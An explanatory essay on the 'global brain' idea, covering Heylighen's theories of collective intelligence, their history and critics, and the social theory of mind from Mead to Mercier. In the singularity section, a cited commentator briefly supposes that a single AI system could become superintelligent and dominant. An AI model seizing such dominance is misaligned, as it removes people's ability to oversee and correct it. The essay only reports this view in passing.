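# The global brain: collective intelligence and the social origin of minds and values

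## What the global brain is and how the idea arose

The global brain is the network of all people and their information technology, viewed as one distributed intelligence, meaning that no single person, company or computer holds or directs it. Sociologists, librarians and a Jesuit priest developed versions of the idea before the internet existed. Since the 1990s, Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has led the effort to make it a research subject.

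*Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011), a history of the idea, describes the global brain as a metaphor for a "collectively intelligent network" of people, computers, knowledge bases and communication links. Heylighen writes that, like a brain, this network makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers ideas. *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) drops the metaphor and defines the global brain as "the distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" as they interact via the internet. Unlike a metaphor, which only has to be helpful, this definition asserts that such an intelligence exists, so a reader may fairly ask for evidence.

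Heylighen asks his readers to think of the global brain as a process rather than a giant machine with a will of its own. He points out that a human brain has no little person inside who watches the signals and gives the orders, only neurons that sometimes support and sometimes compete with one another, and he expects the planetary network to have no central controller either. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which Heylighen wrote for the website of an earlier project, uses the term in both a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense is a web whose algorithms learn from its users, and the wide sense, which the definitions above express, is the whole global community interacting through the internet.

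### Groups, systems and organisms

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to do better at a task than its members do alone. If five friends on a pub quiz team each know a different subject, the team will beat its best player. If one of them is an expert and the others talk her out of her right answers, the team may still beat its average player but do worse than the expert would have done alone. Any claim of collective intelligence therefore needs to specify whether the group does better than its average member or better than its best. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the best-known examples are ants, termites and bees. The distinction matters a great deal among people but hardly at all among these insects, because one ant is about as clever as another.

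A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but is unexpected given the rules the parts obey. For example, when one driver brakes on a crowded motorway, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon there is a jam that moves slowly backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. No driver follows a rule about moving backwards, but a detailed enough simulation of the drivers would produce the jam, which is why philosophers call this kind of emergence weak.

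A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that adjust to one another, with no part in full control. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, lists stock markets and the immune system among the standard examples. In a stock market, each trader buys or sells in response to a price that the other traders have produced, and so changes the price they respond to.

A superorganism is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. An ant colony feeds and defends itself as a unit, though each ant is itself an animal. Heylighen admits that human society fits the description less well. He compares it to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone as well as together, and adds that people, unlike ants, are by nature ambivalent about the groups they belong to. He asks how far it helps to model society as if it were an organism. Even if the model proved useful, that would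 not show that humanity is one living being. In the later history he concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

### Intelligence, mind and values

Writers on the global brain tend to make three claims at once:

1. The network is intelligent. It solves problems that its members could not solve alone, or could not solve as well.
2. The network is a mind, with beliefs, aims or experiences of its own.
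3. Interaction within the network produces values, and values worth having.

Evidence for one of these claims shouldn't be taken as evidence for all of them, though it often is. Nobody knows how many loaves a large city will eat tomorrow, which bakers will fall ill, or what the harvest was like in every region that grows the wheat. Prices combine scraps of this knowledge from many people, and the bread arrives. This can reasonably be called collective intelligence, since no baker or official could do the job alone. But we can explain it without supposing that the market has a mind. Only the people in it have opinions about bread or suffer when the price falls. Nor does the market have to produce any values, because buyers already have their own wants. If they want cigarettes, the market supplies them in the same way as bread.

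Heylighen compares the global brain to a market. Principia Cybernetica Web says the global brain's goals will be those of humanity, much as a market's overall goal is to satisfy demand. One user gets more early jazz, for example, and another more baroque music. According to the same page, markets also bring booms, busts, inequality and pollution, and a global brain may likewise need occasional regulation. In this account, the network serves values people already hold. Heylighen goes further in *The Global Superorganism*, where he predicts a worldwide consensus about values and standards. This is a claim about how interaction changes values, and markets' success in supplying goods doesn't support it.

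He makes a bolder claim about mind than the market comparison suggests. He defines a feeling as the reaction of a goal-seeking system to something that helps or hinders its goals, and by that definition the network has feelings. For example, when a dangerous new virus appears, millions of people start searching for news of it and discussing what to do. But the conclusion depends entirely on this definition. People who doubt that a network feels anything accept that alarm spreads through it, but question whether there is any experience present besides those of the millions of people.

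A value is a standard by which agents judge something better or worse. Ethical values concern conduct, such as keeping a promise or sparing a prisoner. Aesthetic values concern taste, as when listeners judge one melody better than another. Intellectual values concern belief and inquiry, such as preferring evidence to rumour and a proof to a hunch. A community may do well by one kind and badly by another. For example, a laboratory might have exacting standards of evidence but staff who treat each other terribly.

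A standard can arise from interaction without being good. For centuries European gentlemen held one another to a code, clearly a product of their social life, under which an insult called for a duel. Someone who wants to show that networks produce values worth having must therefore show both that the values come from the interaction and that they are good.

### Organism, encyclopaedia, higher consciousness

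Heylighen divides the history of the idea into three strands. Thinkers in the first treated society as a living system, those in the second wanted a universal store of knowledge, and those in the third looked forward to a higher level of consciousness. The three groups also expected different things of human values.

The comparison of society to a body goes back at least to Aristotle. Its leading modern exponent was the British philosopher Herbert Spencer (1820–1903). In *Principles of Sociology*, Spencer asked whether a society is an entity or only a collective name for a number of individuals. He concluded that it is an entity, because he thought lasting relations among parts make something a whole, and the arrangements within a nation persist, unlike those among people at a lecture. He then listed the traits that societies share with organisms: both grow, become more complex as they grow,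 have parts that depend more and more on each other, and long outlive those parts. He did not extend the comparison to a brain, because he found no centre of consciousness in society.

The oldest moral drawn from comparing society to an organism is obedience. Heylighen retells the story of the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed the rebellious common people by telling them that the hands should not rise against the other organs, or the whole body would perish. Marxists later rejected the comparison because they thought it excused the existing order, and free-market economists rejected it because they thought it justified totalitarian rule. Spencer had a less unified organism in mind. The historian James Elwick traces it to the invertebrates that naturalists were studying in the 1840s and 1850s, which looked like compounds of semi-independent parts, often with a simple brain in each.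 Spencer could portray such a body as a political assembly in which every part acted in its own interest. Since the comparison can support either submission or self-government, depending on which animal one has in mind, there is good reason not to draw ethical conclusions from it.

The biologist Gregory Stock updated the idea of society as an organism in *Metaman* (1993), where he compared the spread of railways and communication networks to the growth of arteries and nerves. He thought the growth of this planetary organism was beneficial and expected it to overcome floods and famines. Heylighen criticizes this whole line of thought for overlooking conflict and competition, and for studying how things are without also considering how they might be or ought to be.

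The encyclopaedic strand began as a response to the growth of knowledge. Diderot and d'Alembert could still publish the knowledge of their age as a single work, between 1751 and 1772, but by the end of the nineteenth century there was too much of it. The Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of what is now information science, designed a system of linked documents, and in 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened. The result would be "the moving image of the world, its memory, its true duplicate", in Heylighen's translation, and anyone could consult it on a screen from an armchair. Otlet's vision centres on an intellectual value, complete knowledge open to everybody.

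In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1938) wrote that people keep together through a sense of common ends, rather than merely finding themselves together like a swarm of herrings. He proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date for everyone on the planet. He expected it to give humanity a common understanding, and with it a common purpose. He called its creation a way to world peace, "dissolving human conflict into unity".

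Wells is partly right, since some quarrels rest on ignorance and shared facts can end them. But two countries may agree on every measurement of a river and still fight over the water, and Wells gives little reason to think that common knowledge would lead to common purpose. Wikipedia, which volunteers began to write in 2001, had over three million articles in English by 2010. Heylighen judges that it approaches the world memory Otlet and Wells had hoped for, but is "still far from an active, autonomous 'global brain'". Something close to the encyclopaedia Wells wanted therefore exists, but it has not brought the peace he expected. Heylighen's wider objection is that thinkers in this strand trust rational planning too much and forget how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context.

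In the third strand, peace and knowledge were steps towards a greater goal, the union of humanity. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that as evolution makes living things more complex, it also makes them more conscious. After the biosphere, the layer of life around the Earth, he expected the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication in which humanity would achieve spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955. The British physicist Peter Russell simplified the idea and gave it its name in *The Awakening Earth* (1982), published in America a year later as *The Global Brain*. Russell hoped that meditation and other ways of raising consciousness might help people worldwide to work together more deeply. A change in values is central to this strand because the union is supposed to overcome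 the division of people into separate selves with rival aims.

The internet made a global brain seem closer. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, proposed that a tightly connected network of computers could give rise to a self-organising global structure with higher powers of information processing. They argued partly that complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts, and that the Earth would soon have about ten billion people, roughly as many as the neurons in a brain. Heylighen replies that the accepted figure for neurons is now nearer a hundred billion. A more serious problem is that having many parts is not enough, since a desert has far more grains of sand than a brain has neurons, yet has no mind. Without an account of how and why the new level would emerge, Heylighen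 suspects that this line of thought is wishful.

### The Global Brain Group and its institute

Heylighen set out to supply the missing account. In 1990 he joined the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a shared philosophy over the internet. Its founder, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, had predicted that evolution would integrate human beings into a "superbeing". In 1996 Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group. It was mostly a mailing list, with a first workshop in 2001, but it brought together people who had approached the idea separately, including Stock, Russell, Turchin and Mayer-Kress. The members wanted to replace the metaphors with mechanisms, which Heylighen drew from evolutionary theory and from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems.

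The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012, with Heylighen as director. It belongs to the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA) at his university. CLEA says a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation made the institute possible. *Wiring the global brain* (2019), an editorial in PESA Agora by the philosopher of education Michael Peters, lists the institute's aims. They were to develop a theory of the global brain, build a mathematical model and simulation of it, and survey the technical and social changes that influence it. The institute would also investigate how these changes affect "measures of globally intelligent organization", among them education, democracy, freedom, peace and well-being.

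If peace and freedom are measures of how intelligently the world is organised, as that last aim suggests, then a network that coordinates people superbly in the service of a tyrant is unintelligent by definition. The word can be used that way, but then it is no discovery that intelligent networks are good ones. Whether networks that solve problems well also tend towards freedom and peace is an empirical question, and answering it requires measuring the problem-solving and the freedom separately.

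Peters finds the idea attractive but has a different worry, that it is incomplete because it leaves out ownership. Undersea cables carry about 99 percent of internet data, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon own shares in a fast-growing number of them. This does not refute the claim that nobody controls the global brain, since owning a cable does not mean deciding what people say through it. But owners can still set the price of access, and that power is hard to describe in a theory that places control nowhere in particular.

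Later thinking on the subject falls into four main views. Heylighen's optimistic view is that the network organises itself and comes to serve everyone. The social view of mind holds that people learn to think from others. The plural view is that advanced AI will lead to a society of people and machines rather than, as others expect, a single superior mind. The warning view is that networks pursue goals nobody chose. These views differ on three questions: whether a network of minds can be a mind, whether connecting minds makes them more intelligent, and whether the resulting values would be good and a powerful AI would keep them.

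## The optimistic view: a network that organises itself and comes to serve everyone

Heylighen's account of how a global brain could emerge starts from a problem that earlier writers skipped. Natural selection favours organisms that look after themselves and their offspring, so it is hard to see why billions of self-interested people would form one cooperative system, let alone a benevolent one.

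He and his colleagues first explain how cooperation could evolve, how people could coordinate without a leader, and how the web could learn where to find answers and whom to ask. They then make the much bolder claim that the finished network will seek the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

### How selfish agents might come to cooperate

Suppose the fishermen of a village share the cost of a harbour wall. The wall also protects the boat of a man who refuses to pay. He is a free rider, someone who benefits from the efforts of others without contributing. If enough fishermen do the same, the wall won't be built. Living things have sometimes merged into larger wholes despite free riders, but according to Heylighen, most biologists think such mergers are rare and difficult because the whole needs a way to protect itself from exploitation.

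Turchin calls such a merger a metasystem transition, in which a new level of control forms over separate systems and they become parts of a larger one. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the origin of life and the step from single cells to many-celled organisms as examples, and predicts that the global brain will be another. *The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2024) describes how cells became organisms. Cells of one type first formed a colony, then specialised into tissues and organs. In animals, some cells became neurons, which coordinate distant parts of the body by carrying signals between them, and the network of neurons eventually developed a hub, the brain. By then selection was acting on whole organisms as well as on their cells, and organisms evolved controls against cells that used shared resources without contributing, though cancer can develop when those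 controls fail.

Nearly all the cells in a body descend from a single fertilised egg and share its genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms. Strangers in a city have no such genetic reason to make sacrifices for each other. Heylighen proposes that culture takes the place of shared genes in human society.

Heylighen developed this idea in 1995 with the social scientist Donald Campbell. In a close-knit group people imitate one another, and the majority presses its beliefs and morals on the minority. A free rider is usually in a minority of one and so feels this pressure most. Groups whose rules best promote cooperation then outcompete the others. Heylighen concludes that as communication spreads across the globe, cooperation will extend to larger and larger groups.

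The Australian evolutionist John Stewart reached a similar conclusion by starting from exploitation. A warlord who seizes a community to exploit it has a selfish reason to protect his subjects from attack, settle their quarrels and punish those who live off the rest. If he ruins the community, a rival with a richer and stronger one will push him aside. In time he becomes something like a government.

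Both arguments depend on competition. A majority will enforce whatever it believes, whether that means paying for the harbour wall or burning witches, and only rivalry between groups eliminates the bad rules. The warlord, too, governs well because another warlord might replace him. But a global brain would include everybody, so it would have no outside rival. These mechanisms may explain how cooperation grew from villages to nations, but they give us no reason to expect good rules once only one group is left.

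Heylighen's recent work with Shima Beigi and Clément Vidal relies less on rival groups. They argue that selection favours synergy, meaning relationships in which both sides do better together than apart. For example, a coral polyp shelters algae, and the algae feed the polyp. Relationships that harm both sides tend to end because one side dies or leaves, or the two find a better arrangement. A relationship in which one side gains at the other's expense can continue until a variation appears that benefits both, and that variation is then likely to take over. Heylighen and his colleagues point to parasites that evolve into helpers. This may take a very long time. Malaria parasites have lived off humans for thousands of years without becoming useful to them.

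Heylighen also addresses the worry that a new level of control would reduce people's freedom. He argues that a society more like an organism would be freer and more diverse, because biologists now see organisms as decentralised systems whose intelligence arises from free interaction among their parts, rather than as rigid machines. Paulo Garrido disagreed in a 1990s message that Heylighen forwarded to the Global Brain Group. He objected that an organism can exist only by limiting what its components do, and that in this case we are the components. He thought that if society ever did become an organism with its own brain, we should most probably kill it.

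### Coordination through traces

People who are willing to cooperate still have to coordinate, and billions of people cannot all meet to do it. Ants coordinate by scent. An ant that has found food leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and, if they find food too, add to it. The scent evaporates, so the trail fades once the food has gone. Coordination through traces that agents leave in a shared environment is called stigmergy.

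Heylighen thinks that wikis work in the same way. Someone writes two sentences about a Norwegian village. A reader notices that the population figure is out of date and corrects it, and another adds a photograph. They don't need to talk to each other, because each can see from the page what remains to be done. The more they write, the more there is for others to improve, which leads to further contributions. Wikipedia is his most impressive example, and he finds the same pattern in open-source software. Researchers have since tried coordinating AI agents this way.

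He also argues that this kind of cooperation largely escapes the free-rider problem. Economists call knowledge non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Someone who reads the article on the village without contributing to it takes nothing from its authors, who may even gain a reputation or useful corrections. Nobody has to police the readers the way the fishermen have to police each other.

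Stigmergy, in which people respond to the traces others leave in a shared work, copes well with people who only take. Vandals and spammers are a different problem because they add false or unwanted material, which other people may build on. The method can go badly wrong even among ants. Army ants that lose the main trail sometimes follow each other's scent in a circle until they die of exhaustion.

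### A web that learns from its users

In 1996 Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed algorithms to make the web learn. They took the idea from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, by which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active in close succession. As Heylighen explains in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), when a user visits two pages within a short interval, the system adds weight to the link between them, or creates a link if there was none. Each page shows only the links that have reached a minimum weight.

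Three rules determine how links gain weight. The first, use, adds weight to a link when someone follows it from one page to a second. The second, symmetry, adds a smaller amount to the link in the opposite direction, since readers of the second page may well want the first. The third, transitivity, strengthens a direct link from the first page to a third when someone goes from the first to the second and then to the third.

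A small example has three pages, on bread, yeast and fermentation. The bread page links to the yeast page and the yeast page links to the fermentation page, each with a weight of 2, and there are no other links. With numbers chosen only for illustration, use adds 1 to a link, transitivity adds 0.5 and symmetry adds 0.25, and a page shows only links with a weight of at least 2. Four readers go from bread to yeast to fermentation. Five later readers take the new direct link from bread to fermentation.

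| Link | At the start | After four readers go via yeast | After five more go direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread to yeast | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Yeast to fermentation | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bread to fermentation | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Yeast to bread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fermentation to yeast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fermentation to bread | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The first four readers add 0.5 each to the direct link from bread to fermentation, bringing its weight to 2, and the bread page begins to show it. Each of the next five readers adds 1 by following it, and by the ninth reader it is the strongest link on the page. The links in the opposite direction have gained some weight but remain hidden. No editor chose the link from bread to fermentation, and none of the nine readers intended to recommend it.

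Heylighen also proposed a way for this web to "think". A software agent activates pages that match a user's interests, and the activation spreads along the links in proportion to their weights. A search about bread can then reach the page on fermentation even if the word "bread" doesn't appear on it. He thinks this would especially help people who have only a vague idea of what they are looking for.

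The learning web is the most precise of Heylighen's mechanisms, and it is good evidence that a network can acquire knowledge nobody deliberately put there. It is much weaker evidence about values. Heylighen says the web would come to reflect its users' preferences, but the algorithm records only their visits. A frightened person with a headache who clicks through to a page on brain tumours strengthens that link as much as a medical student does, and the next person with a headache will find the page sooner.

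### Problems that travel until someone can solve them

Heylighen's later model, challenge propagation, improves on this by counting benefits. In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen treats both people and devices as agents in a network whose links have direction and weight. The links carry "challenges", which may be problems, questions or opportunities. An agent that receives a challenge deals with as much of it as possible and passes on the rest. A link gains weight whenever agents benefit from a challenge it carried.

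A farmer, for instance, finds brown spots on her tomato plants and asks a neighbour about them. The neighbour doesn't know what they are, but sends a photograph to his niece, a botanist, who recognises a fungus and suggests a treatment. The farmer saves her crop and the niece gets a useful specimen for her research. Next time the farmer will ask the neighbour sooner, or go straight to the niece. If millions of people and machines adjust their connections in this way, problems should take ever shorter routes to someone who can solve them. Heylighen expects more synergy and less conflict as a result.

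The Global Brain Institute set out to test the idea in a large computer simulation. Such a simulation can show what follows if links grow stronger whenever they bring benefits, but not whether real links behave this way. That is difficult to find out because nobody can directly measure what a conversation was worth to the people in it, the way a programmer can assign a benefit to every challenge in a simulation.

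### Return to Eden

Many writers on advanced AI expect an explosion of intelligence, often called the singularity, in which machines rapidly surpass their makers. Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, also expects superhuman intelligence, but argues that it will be spread across all people and their devices rather than contained in a single AI system. He expects its abilities to be so great within a few decades that he describes them with the traditional attributes of God.

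He means the attributes in a pragmatic sense. Omniscience means knowing everything needed to solve our problems. Omnipresence means that help is available anywhere at any time. Omnipotence is the ability to provide any product or service at negligible cost. Omnibenevolence is "aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number". Together they would restore the abundance and peace of the Garden of Eden, although people would keep busy developing their abilities and creating knowledge.

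It is fairly easy to see what technology might contribute to the first three. In a sympathetic summary that HuffPost (2014) published, the author lists artificial intelligence and online courses under omniscience, wearable computers and connected household objects under omnipresence, and robots and 3D printing under omnipotence. We can dispute how far these will go, but they are at least the right sort of thing. The author concedes that omnibenevolence is the hardest of the four to justify by any mechanism and that the case for it has to lean on trends and correlations. It goes roughly like this:

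1. The global brain will bring people education, material abundance and contact with other cultures.
2. People who are better educated, richer and better acquainted with other cultures are less violent and less competitive.
3. So cooperation will replace conflict, and war, slavery and dictatorship will end.
4. So the network will aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

The summary in HuffPost gets as far as the third step. Heylighen's definition of omnibenevolence requires the fourth.

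Abundance has limits even if machines make everything cheaply. Heylighen himself says that human attention, houses with a sea view and seats in parliament will remain scarce. People will go on competing for these. The second premise is based on a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, since peace makes it much easier to get an education and grow rich. There are also terrible exceptions, such as Germany, which was one of the best-educated countries in the world when the Nazis came to power.

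Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth doesn't follow. Neighbours who never quarrel may not care about each other's happiness, and a network in which nobody fights may likewise have no aim beyond the separate aims of its members.

The earlier mechanisms don't supply the missing step either. In challenge propagation, a link grows stronger when the agents who use it benefit. If one burglar tells another about an empty house and both profit, their link grows stronger despite the owner's loss, because the owner isn't part of that link. Heylighen could reply that the burglary is now a challenge for the owner, who will pass it to the police. He would be right, and this may well make the network better at catching burglars. But it works best for owners who can get help from others and offer something in return. If a sick man has nothing that anyone wants, those who help him gain little,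 and the links that lead to him stay weak. A network can therefore become very good at solving its members' problems without aiming at everyone's happiness.

Heylighen reports that since 2001 the Brussels public transport company had offered a website that worked out the quickest combination of tram, bus, subway and walking. In his essay on utopia, he imagines extending it so that each traveller's software agent negotiates price and waiting time with buses, roaming vans and private drivers, getting the traveller to their destination quickly and cheaply. But the quickest route for a noisy bus might run past a hospital, so he adds a rule that forbids it. Bus journeys may also cost less than train journeys but pollute more, so he has the government tax buses and subsidise trains until the train is cheaper. The network finds the best route efficiently, but it protects patients and air quality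 only because people decided that it should. If the government instead taxed trains to please the owners of bus companies, the same network would fill the buses just as efficiently.

*Return to Eden?* appeared in a 2015 collection of essays about the singularity that Goertzel edited with his father Ted. In *Dialogue 11.1*, from the same book, a commentator grants that a benevolent global brain could plausibly come to organise the world, but doesn't consider this "particularly likely", since a single AI system might become superintelligent and dominant first.

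### Goertzel's Web mind

In the late 1990s Goertzel forecast that within a decade or two the internet would become a largely autonomous intelligent system, which he called the global Web mind. AI software would run on tens of thousands of company networks and draw people's work, questions and answers into its own thinking. He distinguished this from the higher collective consciousness that Russell hoped for, though he thought the Web mind might well lead to it. At first people would consult the Web mind through their computers as something separate from themselves. Later they would merge with it, perhaps through implants or just by doing more and more of their work and leisure online. He compared the change with the arrival of language or civilisation.

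The deadline has passed. Goertzel was right that the writing people put on the web would become raw material for machine intelligence. But companies build the strongest AI models one at a time, in data centres, and none grew out of the network as a whole. This counts against his forecast of how machine intelligence would arise, but not against Heylighen's wider idea of a network of people and machines, which can include these models.

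On the group's mailing list, Russell said he had no doubt that a global brain was developing, but asked whether it would turn out sane or insane. He thought a civilisation as self-centred as ours resembled a cancer that destroys the body it lives in. Mayer-Kress replied that the comparison fails because a global brain would be a coherent structure in which nations would support the whole out of self-interest. Goertzel treated sanity as an engineering problem. He thought a global brain would be sane if its parts understood one another, and that designers could repair it as it ran.

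By that standard, though, an army whose units communicate perfectly would be sane whatever war it was fighting. Goertzel also conceded that, in practice, the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest one. This concession is serious because most people who build such systems have to make money from them.

### The dangers on Heylighen's own list

Heylighen calls his scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it to counter predictions of doom, but he does not expect it to come about easily. He names four main dangers. One is cascading failure, in which a fault spreads because everything is connected. In August 2003, for example, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the failure spread until some fifty million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Another is what he calls psychological parasites, which spread from person to person and make people lose touch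 with reality. He also fears that people will lose their abilities by living passively and unnaturally, and that overly rapid change will provoke a conservative backlash.

He says nobody can predict the exact effect of such disturbances, because small causes can have large effects in a system of this kind. He therefore recommends precautions, including a "global immune system" that would catch the greatest risks early.

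The list is sensible, and the item about psychological parasites in particular has aged well. But all four items are disturbances on the way to utopia, and the list omits the danger that worried Russell and Garrido, which is that the network might work perfectly and still be bad for us. An immune system would be little help against that danger, because it defends the organism it belongs to, whatever that organism is like.

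### Values from evolution

In *The Third Story of the Universe*, last revised in April 2025, Heylighen and his co-authors return to the question of values. They now mostly use Teilhard's word, noosphere, for the worldwide network of people and technology. They say religion was humanity's first story about the universe and gave people values, but many of its factual claims have become hard to believe. The second story, classical science, explains the world as a mechanism and offers no values. They want a third story that both explains the world and offers values.

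Heylighen and colleagues take the Covid pandemic as evidence of how intelligent and resilient the noosphere has become. Scientists all over the world shared data online, sequenced a new virus and developed vaccines in record time. Heylighen and colleagues also note that, although millions died, there was no economic collapse or lasting recession. The scientific effort is strong evidence of collective intelligence, since no laboratory could have done it all alone, but weak evidence of benevolence. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received at least one vaccine dose, while in the poorest countries fewer than one person in ten had.

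The values they propose are fitness, consciousness and synergy. They argue that evolution tends towards greater complexity and awareness, and that unfit arrangements do not last. From this they conclude that we should avoid conflict and waste, look for dealings that benefit everyone, and deepen our knowledge. They also want society to support underprivileged communities and give people the freedom to develop in their own way.

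Most readers will find little to dislike in this list, but it is hard to see how it follows from evolution. The authors warn against the naturalistic fallacy, which is deriving what we ought to do from what is the case, and compare it to expecting to learn from a map where you should travel. But the direction of evolution is also a fact about what is the case, so we can't derive what we ought to do from it either. If we want our way of life to last, it makes sense to avoid whatever cannot last, but it doesn't follow that whatever lasts is good. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and people could rightly condemn it without knowing whether it was stable.

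Heylighen would not need to derive values from evolution if people everywhere already agreed on what matters. In 2007 he claimed something close to this, that the basic values behind different political and ethical systems are "effectively universal". Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that global communication has plainly not made societies more alike. He says disagreement over which values are universal, and who gets to assert them, has grown as China has risen. He now thinks it more likely that several superorganisms will compete far into the future. This would restore the rivalry that Heylighen's account of cooperation depends on, but there would then be no single global brain, which is what the account was meant to explain.

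## The social view of mind: thinking learned from others

Heylighen starts with people who already have minds and asks what happens when a network connects them. Philosophers and psychologists in an older tradition ask how a person comes to have a mind at all. They answer that we learn to think by dealing with other people, so a lot of the thinking we now do alone first took place between people.

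The social view is a theory of individual minds. It doesn't imply that a group has a mind of its own, though the two claims are easy to confuse. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its part in the economy, and calls the system "functionally more intelligent than he was". That may be true, but if the scribe learned arithmetic from his teachers, the social view is right about him however intelligent the system was. And the system would have worked just as well if scribes had been born knowing arithmetic.

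### Mead's ball game

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) worked out the theory in detail, much of it in his teaching at Chicago. He never published a philosophical monograph, and others compiled his best-known book, *Mind, Self, and Society*, from students' notes and manuscripts after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *George Herbert Mead* explains that his argument begins with animals. One dog barks, and another barks back or runs away. For Mead, the meaning of the bark lies in the second dog's response, though neither dog understands that meaning.

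People can understand their own gestures because they hear them too. Someone who shouts "Don't walk!" at a friend stepping into traffic hears the same words as the friend and may feel himself pull back. Mead calls a gesture a significant symbol when it arouses the same response in the person who makes it as in others. Once we can respond to our own words as others would, we can talk to ourselves when alone. Mead thinks mind appears at this point, which is why he calls it "essentially a social phenomenon".

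Having a self also requires seeing one's own actions from the organised standpoint of a group, which Mead called the generalized other. A child who plays at being a doctor only has to anticipate what the patient will say, but a second baseman has to know what every other player on the field is likely to do, and he learns to see his own play from the standpoint of the whole game. A family, a club or a political party can supply such a standpoint too.

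Mead distinguishes the "me", the self as it looks from such a standpoint, from the "I", which acts. The "me" approves or criticises what the "I" has just done. But nothing settles in advance exactly what the "I" will do, and a catch nobody has made before may change how the whole team plays. So Mead doesn't think people are simply copies of their society.

If he is right, the critic in our heads applies standards we took from other people, and these may be as bad as the duellists' code. Mead thought we could also learn to see ourselves from the standpoint of ever wider communities, which he connected with a cosmopolitan outlook. That often helps, but wider communities don't always have better standards. A member of a small sect that refused to own slaves would have gained nothing by adopting the standpoint of the slave-owning country around it.

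### How thinking moves inside

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) reached a similar view by studying children. He held that every higher mental function, such as deliberate attention or reasoning, appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. In his example of pointing, a baby reaches for a toy she can't get. Her mother sees the outstretched hand and brings the toy. At first only the mother treats the movement as a sign, but in time the baby makes it for her mother to see.

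Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they draw or build, which psychologists now call private speech. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought it was immature speech that ignores the listener and later fades away. Vygotsky thought it develops into silent thought. When he made a task harder, for instance by not giving a child the right pencil for a drawing, the talk nearly doubled. When he put children among others who were deaf or spoke another language, and so couldn't understand them, it fell sharply. This drop counts against Piaget's view, since company shouldn't matter if the talk ignores listeners. It is less clear that the talk helps, since children may talk more during harder tasks only because they are frustrated.

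Apes also live in groups and gesture to each other, so a social theory of mind has to explain why they don't develop human minds. The American psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks they mostly lack shared intentionality, the ability to form a joint goal with someone and to know that both are attending to the same thing. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at learning from a demonstration and at understanding gestures. Critics objected that the experimenters were human, which may have favoured the children.

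Tomasello's "cultural ratchet" extends the point from one childhood to many generations. People who learn accurately from each other can keep an improvement and add to it, so knowledge accumulates without any individual having to reconstruct the whole, as Evans and colleagues put it. For example, a ten-year-old can do long division with numerals that took mathematicians centuries to develop.

### Reasoning for argument

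Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two French cognitive scientists, apply the social view to reasoning. They think reasoning evolved for exchanging reasons, which means finding arguments that will persuade others and judging the arguments that others offer. People who reason alone tend to collect arguments for what they already believe, which would be a strange defect if reasoning had evolved to help individuals find the truth by themselves. On this view, one-sided reasoning works properly when other people argue back, just as a barrister can argue only her own side because somebody opposes her and a jury listens to both.

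If this theory is right, people should judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people some of their own earlier arguments as if they were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments.

In *Reasoning as a social competence*, Sperber and Mercier draw on the selection task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could. Only about one person in ten gets it right.

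David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave an abstract version of the task to 143 college students. Thirty-two worked alone, and the rest worked in twenty groups of five or six. In half the groups, members first tried the task individually. Nine percent of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had reasoned their way to the answer together rather than giving in to pressure or imitating one member.

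The groups clearly did better than their average member, and they may also have done better than their best member. If each student has a 9 percent chance of solving the task alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 percent. For a group of six, it is about 43 percent. So if groups only adopted the right answer whenever a member had it, about two-fifths of them should have succeeded. More did, which suggests that discussion produced answers that no member had at the start. But the 9 percent figure is based on only three students who solved the task. In 2016 Mercier and colleagues found that 20 percent solved it alone, and at that rate between 67 and 74 percent of groups would contain a solver, which would explain almost the whole effect without discussion producing any new answers.

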